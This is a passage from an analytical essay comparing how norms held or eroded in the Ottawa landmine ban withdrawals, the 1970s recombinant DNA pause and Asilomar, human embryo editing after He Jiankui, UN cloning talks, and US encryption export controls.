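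Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The drafters did not want countries to drop the ban just when it began to matter. Ukraine announced a withdrawal in June 2025, and its foreign ministry argued that the treaty had unjustly limited the country's ability to defend itself, as Petrenko (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*. In July, however, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) contains the whole notification, a single sentence that cites the general law of treaties and gives no reasons.

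Norway, Switzerland, Austria and several other members formally objected. At a meeting in December 2025, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The declaration settled the legal question for them but had little effect on the war. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has continued to make and lay mines, including types that drones can drop.

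The United States had made this easier. The Biden administration approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in late 2024, and Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* reports two deliveries before the end of that year. The Trump administration then reversed the earlier limits on American use in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Researchers who examined images think American aircraft may have scattered mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. They identified antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban even for members, but the system that dispensed them also carries antipersonnel mines. This is so far only a possible breach of the norm, and the United States never joined the treaty.

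### Whether mines are worth having

All five governments that left the Ottawa Convention cited the threat from Russia, though Finland's formal notice referred only to a worse security situation. Russia never joined the convention, and it has laid mines in Ukraine on a scale that the *Landmine Monitor* calls the largest in decades. The five governments therefore thought that a treaty binding only the defender favoured the attacker. Poland warned in its notice to the United Nations that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". The Baltic states are also small, with little room to retreat, and Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia to watch. A minefield can delay an invader while allies arrive, and the prospect of delay may deter an invasion.

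Russian minefields did a great deal to stop Ukraine's offensive of summer 2023, which seems to support the case for antipersonnel mines. But the Russians had also laid antivehicle mines and covered the minefields with artillery and helicopters. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026), complains that nobody in the Polish debate produced data showing that antipersonnel mines in particular had held back Russian troops. Militaries usually answer that these mines stop enemy engineers from lifting antivehicle mines by hand. Latvia similarly told the UN that no alternative could replace what mines provided in combination with other weapons.

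In the 1990s, the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned a study of 26 conflicts, which found that antipersonnel mines had made little difference to how wars ended. The study is old, and a government that wants to hold a road for three days may not care much whether mines affect the outcome of a war. Still, the governments that left the mine ban treaty had the burden of proof, and they published very little to meet it.

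The harm to civilians is much better documented. When Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, ICRC (2025) warned that unexploded bomblets keep displaced families from going home and obstruct rebuilding. It also argued, in *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*, that leaving any such treaty weakens the protection of people in other wars. A country defending itself lays most of its mines on its own soil, so its own farmers live with them afterwards. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears but asked them to follow the treaty's norms even as non-members.

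Norway is now the only NATO country bordering Russia that remains in the Ottawa Convention. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* noted that Norway signalled its continued commitment while the others were leaving. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use them. The threat from Russia therefore did not make leaving inevitable, though Norway gives up less by staying than Finland would have, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north.

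Lebanon made the opposite choice from the five. For years it had cited its security situation as a reason not to join, but it joined in May 2026, in the middle of a war. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as proof of the treaty's importance. It was certainly a useful signal, but Lebanon says it has never produced or exported mines, and it suffers badly from those already in its soil. It had more to gain from help clearing them than from a right to lay new ones.

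### A rejection that looks like an exception

Most of the withdrawing governments tried to sound as if they still believed in the ban. Poland expressed "deep regret" and said its values had not changed. In its notice to the United Nations, Estonia called leaving a "limited and proportionate response" and accepted that the treaty's humanitarian aims were still relevant. At the members' meeting in December 2025, Republic of Lithuania (2025) praised the treaty's humanitarian spirit while defending the decision to leave. Finland, the most direct, said in its notice that leaving would allow it to bring the mines back, and did not mention their victims.

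Most of these governments argued that their circumstances were exceptional. Taken at face value, that argument would make this an application dispute. But the treaty's words "never under any circumstances" rule out such an exception. The phrase was meant to cover war, since a ban that lapses whenever a country fears invasion restrains only countries that have no use for mines.

Lithuania would put the rules of May 1996 in the ban's place. In its 2025 notice to the United Nations, it cited those rules and promised to fence and mark its minefields, keep records of them and clear them once the fighting stopped. Campaigners had abandoned the 1996 rules because they thought no army could follow them reliably in a real war. Lithuania still accepts the older norm that soldiers must try to protect civilians from mines, but it rejects the newer norm that soldiers may not use antipersonnel mines at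 all. Its disagreement with the Ottawa ban is therefore a validity dispute.

Lithuania had used a slightly different argument against the cluster munitions treaty. It said that newer munitions leave fewer unexploded bomblets and that it could use them "responsibly", so much of the reason for the ban no longer applied. The treaty's drafters had already considered this and exempted weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet aims at a single target and can destroy or disable itself. Lithuania could have bought those weapons without leaving the treaty, but it wanted to be free to buy others.

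Ukraine has broken the mine ban more seriously than any of the five countries that withdrew, but it may have damaged the ban less. Its government claimed a legal right to suspend the treaty, and other members replied that no such right exists, which made the rule clearer. Poland's withdrawal was not a violation, because the treaty allows members to leave. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think a norm needs a sense of breach, and a lawful exit removes it, at least for the country that leaves. Poland's government has talked publicly about how many mines it wants, unlike Syria's, which hid its chemical bombs.

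### What has happened since

Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and production may begin by the end of 2026. Polish officials have talked about laying the mines along Poland's borders and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028. President Alexander Stubb had earlier said that the country would store its mines and not use them in peacetime, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. Lithuania has held talks with Poland and Ukraine about producing mines, as Portal Obronny reports. None of the five is among the countries that Human Rights Watch lists as having recently laid mines.

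The agreement broke down before conduct changed, as Vermeer's claim predicts. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine came before both, and it made these governments want mines and doubt the ban, so we can't say that the loss of agreement caused the new production. The treaty did delay production, because Finland and Poland had to debate withdrawal in parliament, give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the UN before they could legally order mines.

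No other country has left the Ottawa Convention. It had 166 members at the end of November 2025, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which had joined earlier that year. The five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession have since brought the total to 162. Vanuatu recently joined the cluster munitions treaty, bringing it to 112 members, according to DanChurchAid (2026). Pacific island states were never likely to use either weapon, so these additions do not make up for the loss of Finland and Poland, which have large armies and border Russia.

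Trade in cluster munitions is growing again among countries outside the treaty that bans them. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and that North Korean ones have been found in Ukraine. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress it planned to supply almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) counts 1,063 people killed or injured by these weapons in 2025, the second-highest yearly total on record.

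## Gene splicing in the 1970s and the editing of human embryos

Biologists have twice tried to restrain their own research before any government required it. In 1974 some of them called for a pause on certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genetic material that joins sequences from different organisms, and their colleagues complied. In 2015 biologists began warning one another not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, but three years later a biologist announced that he had done so. Vermeer thinks the outcomes differed partly because scientists could agree about safety but not about the ethics of editing embryos.

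### The pause of 1974 and the meeting at Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had a method of splicing genes that many laboratories could use. Berg then led a US National Academy of Sciences committee that published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

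The pause was to last until an international meeting could decide what to do next. Berg, who had organised it, later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, but no clear breach has come to light.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most accounts give about 140 participants, but *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives 155, of whom 21 were journalists and 51 came from institutions outside the United States.

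The participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, although they were unsure how dangerous the research was and disagreed about it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. Low-risk work also required a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and a room kept at lower air pressure so that air would flow in. At the highest level, researchers would enter through air locks, shower on leaving, and filter or burn the exhaust air.

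The scientists also proposed biological barriers. Researchers could breed bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter much less. The scientists expected to revise all of these levels, up or down, as they learned more.

Part of the pause continued, and scientists were still not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of any culture that might make something harmful. The participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. The organisers reported nearly unanimous acceptance. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, was one of the few who now thought the worries were exaggerated.

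### Funding rules and their relaxation

The conference had no power over researchers, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did, because it paid for much of America's biomedical research. In 1974 Berg's committee had asked the NIH to set up a group of advisers, which, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar levels and made them a condition of its grants. Companies that took no federal money were exempt, although the larger ones generally said they would comply.

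Researchers then tested some of their fears and found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979, NIH scientists working under the strictest containment found that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

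Relaxing the gene-splicing rules was part of the original agreement. The scientists had promised to match precautions to the evidence, and the evidence turned out to be reassuring. By contrast, Poland and Finland's departure from the mine ban can look like a loss of faith in it.

Scientists had several reasons to comply. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them knew one another and depended on the same funders. Their own staff would have been the first to fall ill if an experiment had gone wrong. The pause delayed their work by some months and ended with a meeting. They also had reason to fear that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not write their own, and at Asilomar lawyers warned them that they could be liable for laboratory infections. With so many practical reasons to comply, it is hard to say how much the belief that the experiments were wrong contributed.

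Rivalry led to at least one breach of the rules once the stakes rose. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Its members treated the first attempt as a violation, though they also risked losing grants.

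### He Jiankui's announcement

By 2013 scientists had CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA by cutting it at a chosen place. Doctors now use it to treat sickle cell disease, and the patients' children do not inherit the change. But editing an embryo alters the *germline*, the cells that pass genes to later generations, so a mistake can be inherited.

Two groups of scientists published warnings in March 2015. One included Berg and David Baltimore, a biologist who had helped him organise Asilomar. That December an international summit chaired by Baltimore went further. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad social consensus that the use was appropriate. They didn't explain how to tell when society had reached a consensus. But in 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded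 that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a simpler way to protect the children of such couples. He Jiankui still claimed that his work met the 2017 conditions. He therefore disputed how the norm applied, not whether it was valid, and almost no other scientist accepted his argument. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

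Several American scientists had known about the project. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, emailed He that the project was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance partly because others knew and did not stop it. Those scientists had a norm for their own experiments, but no clear duty to report a colleague's and nobody obvious to report it to. In 2021 the World Health Organization's advisers recommended a system for reporting unethical or illegal editing, which seems more useful than another statement of principle.

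The announcement is weaker evidence of lost consensus than it first appears. One man broke a norm that most of his colleagues affirmed, they condemned him, and his government jailed him. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect a norm to survive a violation that was condemned and punished in this way. The outcome was still bad, because a single breach was enough to produce children with altered genomes. If one laboratory had quietly broken the 1974 pause, it would probably have caused no harm and gone unnoticed.

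### A moratorium or a list of conditions

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, initially for perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself if it gave public notice, consulted others and established broad agreement among its people. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, strongly backed the proposal.

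Berg signed the call for a moratorium, but Baltimore, who had worked with him on Asilomar, opposed it, partly because he thought a moratorium would be hard to lift. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, did not sign either. Hardly anyone on either side wanted more edited babies at that point. They disagreed about what should end the restraint and whether to call it a moratorium, since the label might remain in use after the reasons for it were gone.

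Two expert reports then set conditions instead of recommending a moratorium. In 2020 a commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could edit reliably without unwanted changes. Even then, the commission would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with few other options. The World Health Organization's advisers published proposals on oversight in 2021. Vermeer points out that one could reasonably read the 2020 conditions as a moratorium, since no one could yet meet them.

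One condition is especially hard to meet because an edit may change some of an embryo's cells and not others, a problem called *mosaicism*. Doctors can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so they can learn little about the other cells from a clean result. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that would solve this.

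### Companies, better tools and new laws

In May 2025 three organisations from the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on embryo editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) reports that they considered it far too risky and ethically fraught. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force, but its backers hoped it would guide national legislatures. They repeated the call in November in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) calls commercial efforts to normalise the practice. Some of the organisations' members develop treatments for patients already born, and another scandal could harm their business too.

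Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, restated the case in August and put lack of medical need first. A couple at risk of passing on a disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help only the few couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites an estimate, covering 19 single-gene disorders, of fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. The 2020 commission thought there might be as many as 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder, and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

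Several American start-ups are still interested. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It closed in March 2026, and she founded another, Origin Genomics. The new company hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026). Max Berry, the co-founder of another company, said at a meeting in Berkeley that editing would bring no real benefit against disease, because screening usually works, and that its proper use was enhancement. If he is right about the market, companies that start with rare diseases will have a strong incentive to move on to height or intelligence.

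He Jiankui is out of prison and working on gene editing again, without support from the Chinese government, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025) reported that he has also vowed to resume work on edited babies.

The safety objection is getting weaker, though it is still serious. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can destroy a whole chromosome. A newer method, *base editing*, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who took no part in the studies, said that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "a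 non-starter" but now considered it possible in the future for treating disease.

Other scientists may have changed their minds without saying so publicly. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026 had heard from researchers who favoured a more liberal approach but were mostly too timid to speak out. This is hearsay from a few people, but if many scientists feel the same way, scientists agree less than they appear to in public.

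Governments, meanwhile, have made the law stricter. Hunt reports that 70 countries now prohibit heritable editing. After He's conviction, China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. Japan's earlier guidelines forbade it but carried no penalty, according to JST (2025). In July 2026 the Japanese parliament passed a law that punishes offenders with up to ten years in prison but still allows basic research, according to Jiji Press' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The penalties begin in July 2027. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University who welcomed the law, warns in UA.News (2026) that people may travel to countries with weaker rules. He also thinks better safety data or changed ethical views could justify revising the law.

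In the United States, the restraint depends on a clause that Congress has attached to its yearly spending laws since 2015. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment might lead to a change.

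No births of edited children are publicly known besides the three from He Jiankui's work. Scientists' agreement may be part of the reason, but so are the difficulty of the technique and criminal law, which can deter even biologists who no longer believe in the norm.

### The United Nations and human cloning

The birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996 raised the prospect of cloned people. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against *reproductive cloning*, the making of cloned babies. The negotiations were difficult even though hardly any government defended the practice.

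But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover *research cloning* as well, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain cells and never implant it. They considered it wrong to create a human embryo to destroy it. Britain, Belgium and other countries where scientists hoped to treat disease with such cells refused. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain immediately said that it would continue to allow research cloning.

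Vermeer attributes the failure to the difficulty of agreeing on ethics. Governments did disagree about the ethics of research cloning, but they already agreed that nobody should make cloned babies, and they could have written a treaty about that alone. Supporters of a total ban would not accept this, because a narrow treaty might seem to approve of what it left out. Many governments rejected a weaker agreement on cluster munitions in 2011 for much the same reason.

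Many countries banned reproductive cloning in their own laws anyway, and no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Cloning also often fails in animals, so the biological difficulty may have deterred people as much as the laws did.

### Does safety unite people where ethics divides them?

Experiments can settle some questions of safety, such as the 1975 disagreement over whether altered bacteria could survive in the gut, but they cannot show whether parents may choose their child's height. Governments can still agree on ethical questions. Nearly all of them have joined the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which rest largely on moral revulsion. The cloning talks suggest that the breadth of a question matters more than whether it is an ethical one. Governments agreed about cloned babies but disagreed when they had to settle the moral status of every embryo at the same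 time.

Agreement based on safety also ends once the technology becomes safe, a weakness that Vermeer's comparison does not show. The agreement on recombinant DNA was meant to end this way, since everyone wanted to resume the research. But many opponents of embryo editing would object to it even if it were perfectly safe. They have been able to side with people like Clark, whose doubts were about the technique, without settling their differences. If base editing keeps improving, the two groups will want different things.

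The length of the wait also complicates the comparison with gene splicing, as do the greater number of embryo researchers and the commercial interests involved. Critics are asking these researchers to hold back for years rather than months, which would make a norm harder to maintain even if nobody had raised an ethical question.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar say its organisers got agreement by leaving out hard subjects. Baltimore opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. The organisers chose most of the participants for their expertise, and ordinary citizens could follow the debate only through journalists. The charge that the organisers excluded ethics is a little too strong, because Berg and colleagues list a session on ethical and legal concerns alongside those on bacteria and viruses. But the final statement deals almost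 entirely with containment.

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, has long argued that scientists in such meetings decide which risks count before the public is asked. She spoke at a 2025 summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that wants a wider debate, called for an international charter on emerging technologies and human dignity (Spiked Media, *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*, 2025). The charter could face the same problem as the cloning negotiations, in which governments could agree on the phrase "human dignity" only by leaving its meaning open.

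Still, a wider debate in the 1970s might not have ruined the agreement. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for gene splicing, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of non-specialist residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Public participation delayed the work but may have made it more acceptable to the neighbours.

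The omission of biological weapons from Asilomar's agenda looks worse in hindsight, because five Soviet scientists joined the consensus there while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that later used gene splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Putting weapons on the agenda would probably not have affected the programme, since the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty banning them and its delegates could hardly have discussed a state secret in front of 21 journalists.

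## Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. From the 1970s the American government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, first by restraining researchers and then by limiting what companies could sell abroad. By the end of 2000 it had dropped most of these limits. Vermeer attributes this to a loss of consensus, but the ease of copying software and growing commercial demand for encryption are rival explanations.

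### Why public keys alarmed the intelligence agencies

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of a coded message needed the same key, which they had to exchange beforehand by courier or some other safe route. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this exchange. In *public-key encryption*, each person has two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. Working out the private key from the public one would take a computer far too long. Two strangers can therefore communicate safely over a line that others are tapping, as online shopping requires.

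The length of a key largely determines how hard it is to guess. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,000 times as many. Public keys must be much longer to give the same protection.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the NSA's fear that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers it could not break, or to notice weaknesses in the ones they already used. They might also learn how to attack American codes, some of which ran on equipment from soon after the Second World War. Even weak encryption would be a problem if enough people used it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th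 Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, which is difficult if they are scrambled.

### The agreement with researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with papers on encryption, and warned that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. Journalists discovered he worked for the NSA. Vermeer treats the letter as the agency's own, but Wallerstein mentions a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Hellman went ahead in October, and the government took no action. He presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could cope with a prosecution better than they could.

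Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, first wanted a law to restrict research. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's internal history (quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Inman then turned to persuasion, and from 1979 the NSA discussed its concerns openly with academics. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and that neither authors nor publishers would have to accept the agency's changes. The only dissenter was George Davida, a professor whom the Patent Office had temporarily ordered to keep his own invention secret. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

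Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of encryption policy. Diffie and Landau call the same episode a "dramatic failure" for the government, which had wanted legal control. They are not neutral, since Diffie was one of the researchers involved and both worked for a computer company, but the numbers support their view. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two of them, which it settled with the authors. The most important ideas were already public. In 1977 *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000 readers had requested the technical report.

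The researchers had agreed only to let the NSA comment on their work, not that publishing it was wrong. There were only a few dozen of them, and most knew one another. Inman later said that the arrangement "fell apart" because the uses of encryption grew rapidly, but *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, describes it as still in effect. The arrangement covered papers, not products, and Wallerstein's description of the study group mentions nobody from the companies that later fought the export controls.

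### Encryption as a munition

American law treated encryption as a munition, so the State Department, advised by the NSA, had to approve each foreign sale and know who the customer was. It could refuse even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere. Diffie and Landau think this policy worked for forty years. For most of that time, nearly all the buyers were governments, so officials hardly needed anyone else's consent.

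By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to sell encryption to ordinary customers. In a 1992 compromise, officials agreed to approve products for export quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind that number, which probably came from political bargaining. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to crack a 40-bit message in eight days. Within months, an MIT student did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer.

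No law restricted encryption inside the United States. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies gave their American customers the weak export version too.

Officials also had trouble deciding what they were controlling. In 1994 they let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook that contained complete encryption programs, but required a licence for a diskette of the same programs. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and charged nobody. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

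Even so, the National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, and American software dominated the market. The council cautioned that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest may explain part of the slow spread. It also cautioned that the major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect.

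### Key escrow and the 1996 report

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market, and officials feared that it would defeat police wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the *Clipper chip*, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA cipher and an 80-bit key. This encryption was much stronger than exporters could normally use. But under an arrangement called *key escrow*, federal agencies would hold parts of each chip's key and give them to investigators with legal authority.

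The White House described the scheme as voluntary, according to ACM (1994), the computer scientists' professional association. Almost every written comment the government received opposed the scheme, but the government adopted it in February 1994. Hardly anyone bought the chip. Foreign companies had no reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government, and better consultation would not have changed that. A talk published by W3C, which sets web standards, summarised a 1997 expert report which found that systems with spare keys for the authorities were inherently less secure and more expensive.

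The National Research Council's committee reported in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the export controls step by step, though not abolishing them, and letting companies export products that used the government's own 56-bit standard. Many critics of the government had expected the committee to side with it. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members were cleared to see secret material, and its chairman had been a senior official under President Ronald Reagan.

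The report supports both explanations of the policy's failure. It argues that government secrecy was incompatible with public consensus, and that officials made agreement harder by taking months or years over decisions that companies needed within weeks. But it also argues that encryption would inevitably spread, because export controls can slow the sale of products and yet "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

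### Other governments decline to follow

American controls had depended on allies. From 1949 the United States, most of Western Europe, Japan and a few others coordinated their exports through CoCom, a committee that aimed to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. The National Research Council notes that CoCom ended in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 members by the late 1990s, including former enemies. The members agree on a list of goods to control, but each makes its own licensing decisions.

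The United States also wanted the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to endorse key escrow. The Cato Institute's *US Government's Encryption Policy Dodge* argued that Congress would be more likely to accept the idea if other governments did. According to Statewatch's *EU*, Britain and France supported the American proposal.

The guidelines that the OECD (1997) adopted in March were non-binding and did not endorse key escrow. They say that countries "may allow" lawful access to keys, but take no position on whether they should. *International Cryptography Policy*, by the privacy group EPIC, overstated this as a rejection of escrow. Software companies had wanted more, and Young (1997) reposted a news report in which a lawyer for the browser maker Netscape called the draft "not helpful". Still, the United States had clearly failed to get escrow endorsed, as Stewart Baker, a former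 NSA official in its delegation, admitted. Vermeer's account of a lost consensus does not fit this case, because governments had never agreed on key escrow.

American diplomats had more success in 1998, when Wassenaar's members agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control stronger ones. Then a 1999 report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies. Diffie and Landau say that governments from Denmark, which had no controls, to France, which had strict ones, now agreed that they needed encryption to protect themselves. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to ten close partners, including the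 United States.

This case supports Vermeer's argument better, because governments had an agreement and distrust helped to undo it. But the agreement was weak from the start, since each member could apply it as it liked.

### The American retreat

In one more compromise, the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years from the start of 1997 if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a new name for much the same idea as escrow. Officials dropped the condition in September 1998, and by then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

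The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online without a licence, arguing that code was speech protected by the First Amendment. He won in a federal district court and again on appeal. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. Vermeer says that such cases reduced the government's power to enforce the controls. They certainly made its legal position look doubtful, although Bernstein's case produced no final ruling.

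Congress was the more immediate threat to the controls. In 1999 a bill to loosen them passed all five committees that had to consider it and was on its way to a vote in the House of Representatives. That September Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would change the rules itself, which let it keep the power to change them again. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces' needs had also become a reason to relax the controls, because they wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong encryption.

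Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. People who published open-source code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. In July, the United States responded to the European decision by dropping licences for exports to the EU and several other countries.

### What the controls cost

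The controls reduced American sales of encryption abroad, as intended. Vermeer reports some evidence that American software companies lost market share to foreign competitors. The National Research Council's findings suggest that in 1996 this was still more a risk than a fact, because foreign companies had not yet replaced the lost American sales.

The damage to trust lasted longer. Vermeer mentions later attempts to put secret weaknesses, or *backdoors*, into encryption standards, and continuing disputes over messaging services whose operators cannot read users' messages. The OECD also discussed key escrow again in a background report for a recent review of its guidelines.

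To comply with the controls, engineers in the 1990s built weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web traffic, including public keys of at most 512 bits. Many left these options in place after the controls ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a cipher. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker on the network could interfere with this step, make both sides use an export-grade key, and then crack it. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

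Foreign governments and companies adopted encryption more slowly than Inman had feared, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were deciding again, his main question would be how quickly researchers could make good encryption available, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

### Would better consultation have saved the controls?

Clipper is the strongest evidence for Vermeer's explanation. Officials designed it largely in secret and adopted it over almost unanimous objections, and companies trusted them less afterwards. More consultation might have led to milder rules that companies could tolerate for longer. The National Research Council thought that unrealistic rules could harm the police and intelligence agencies more than moderate ones would.

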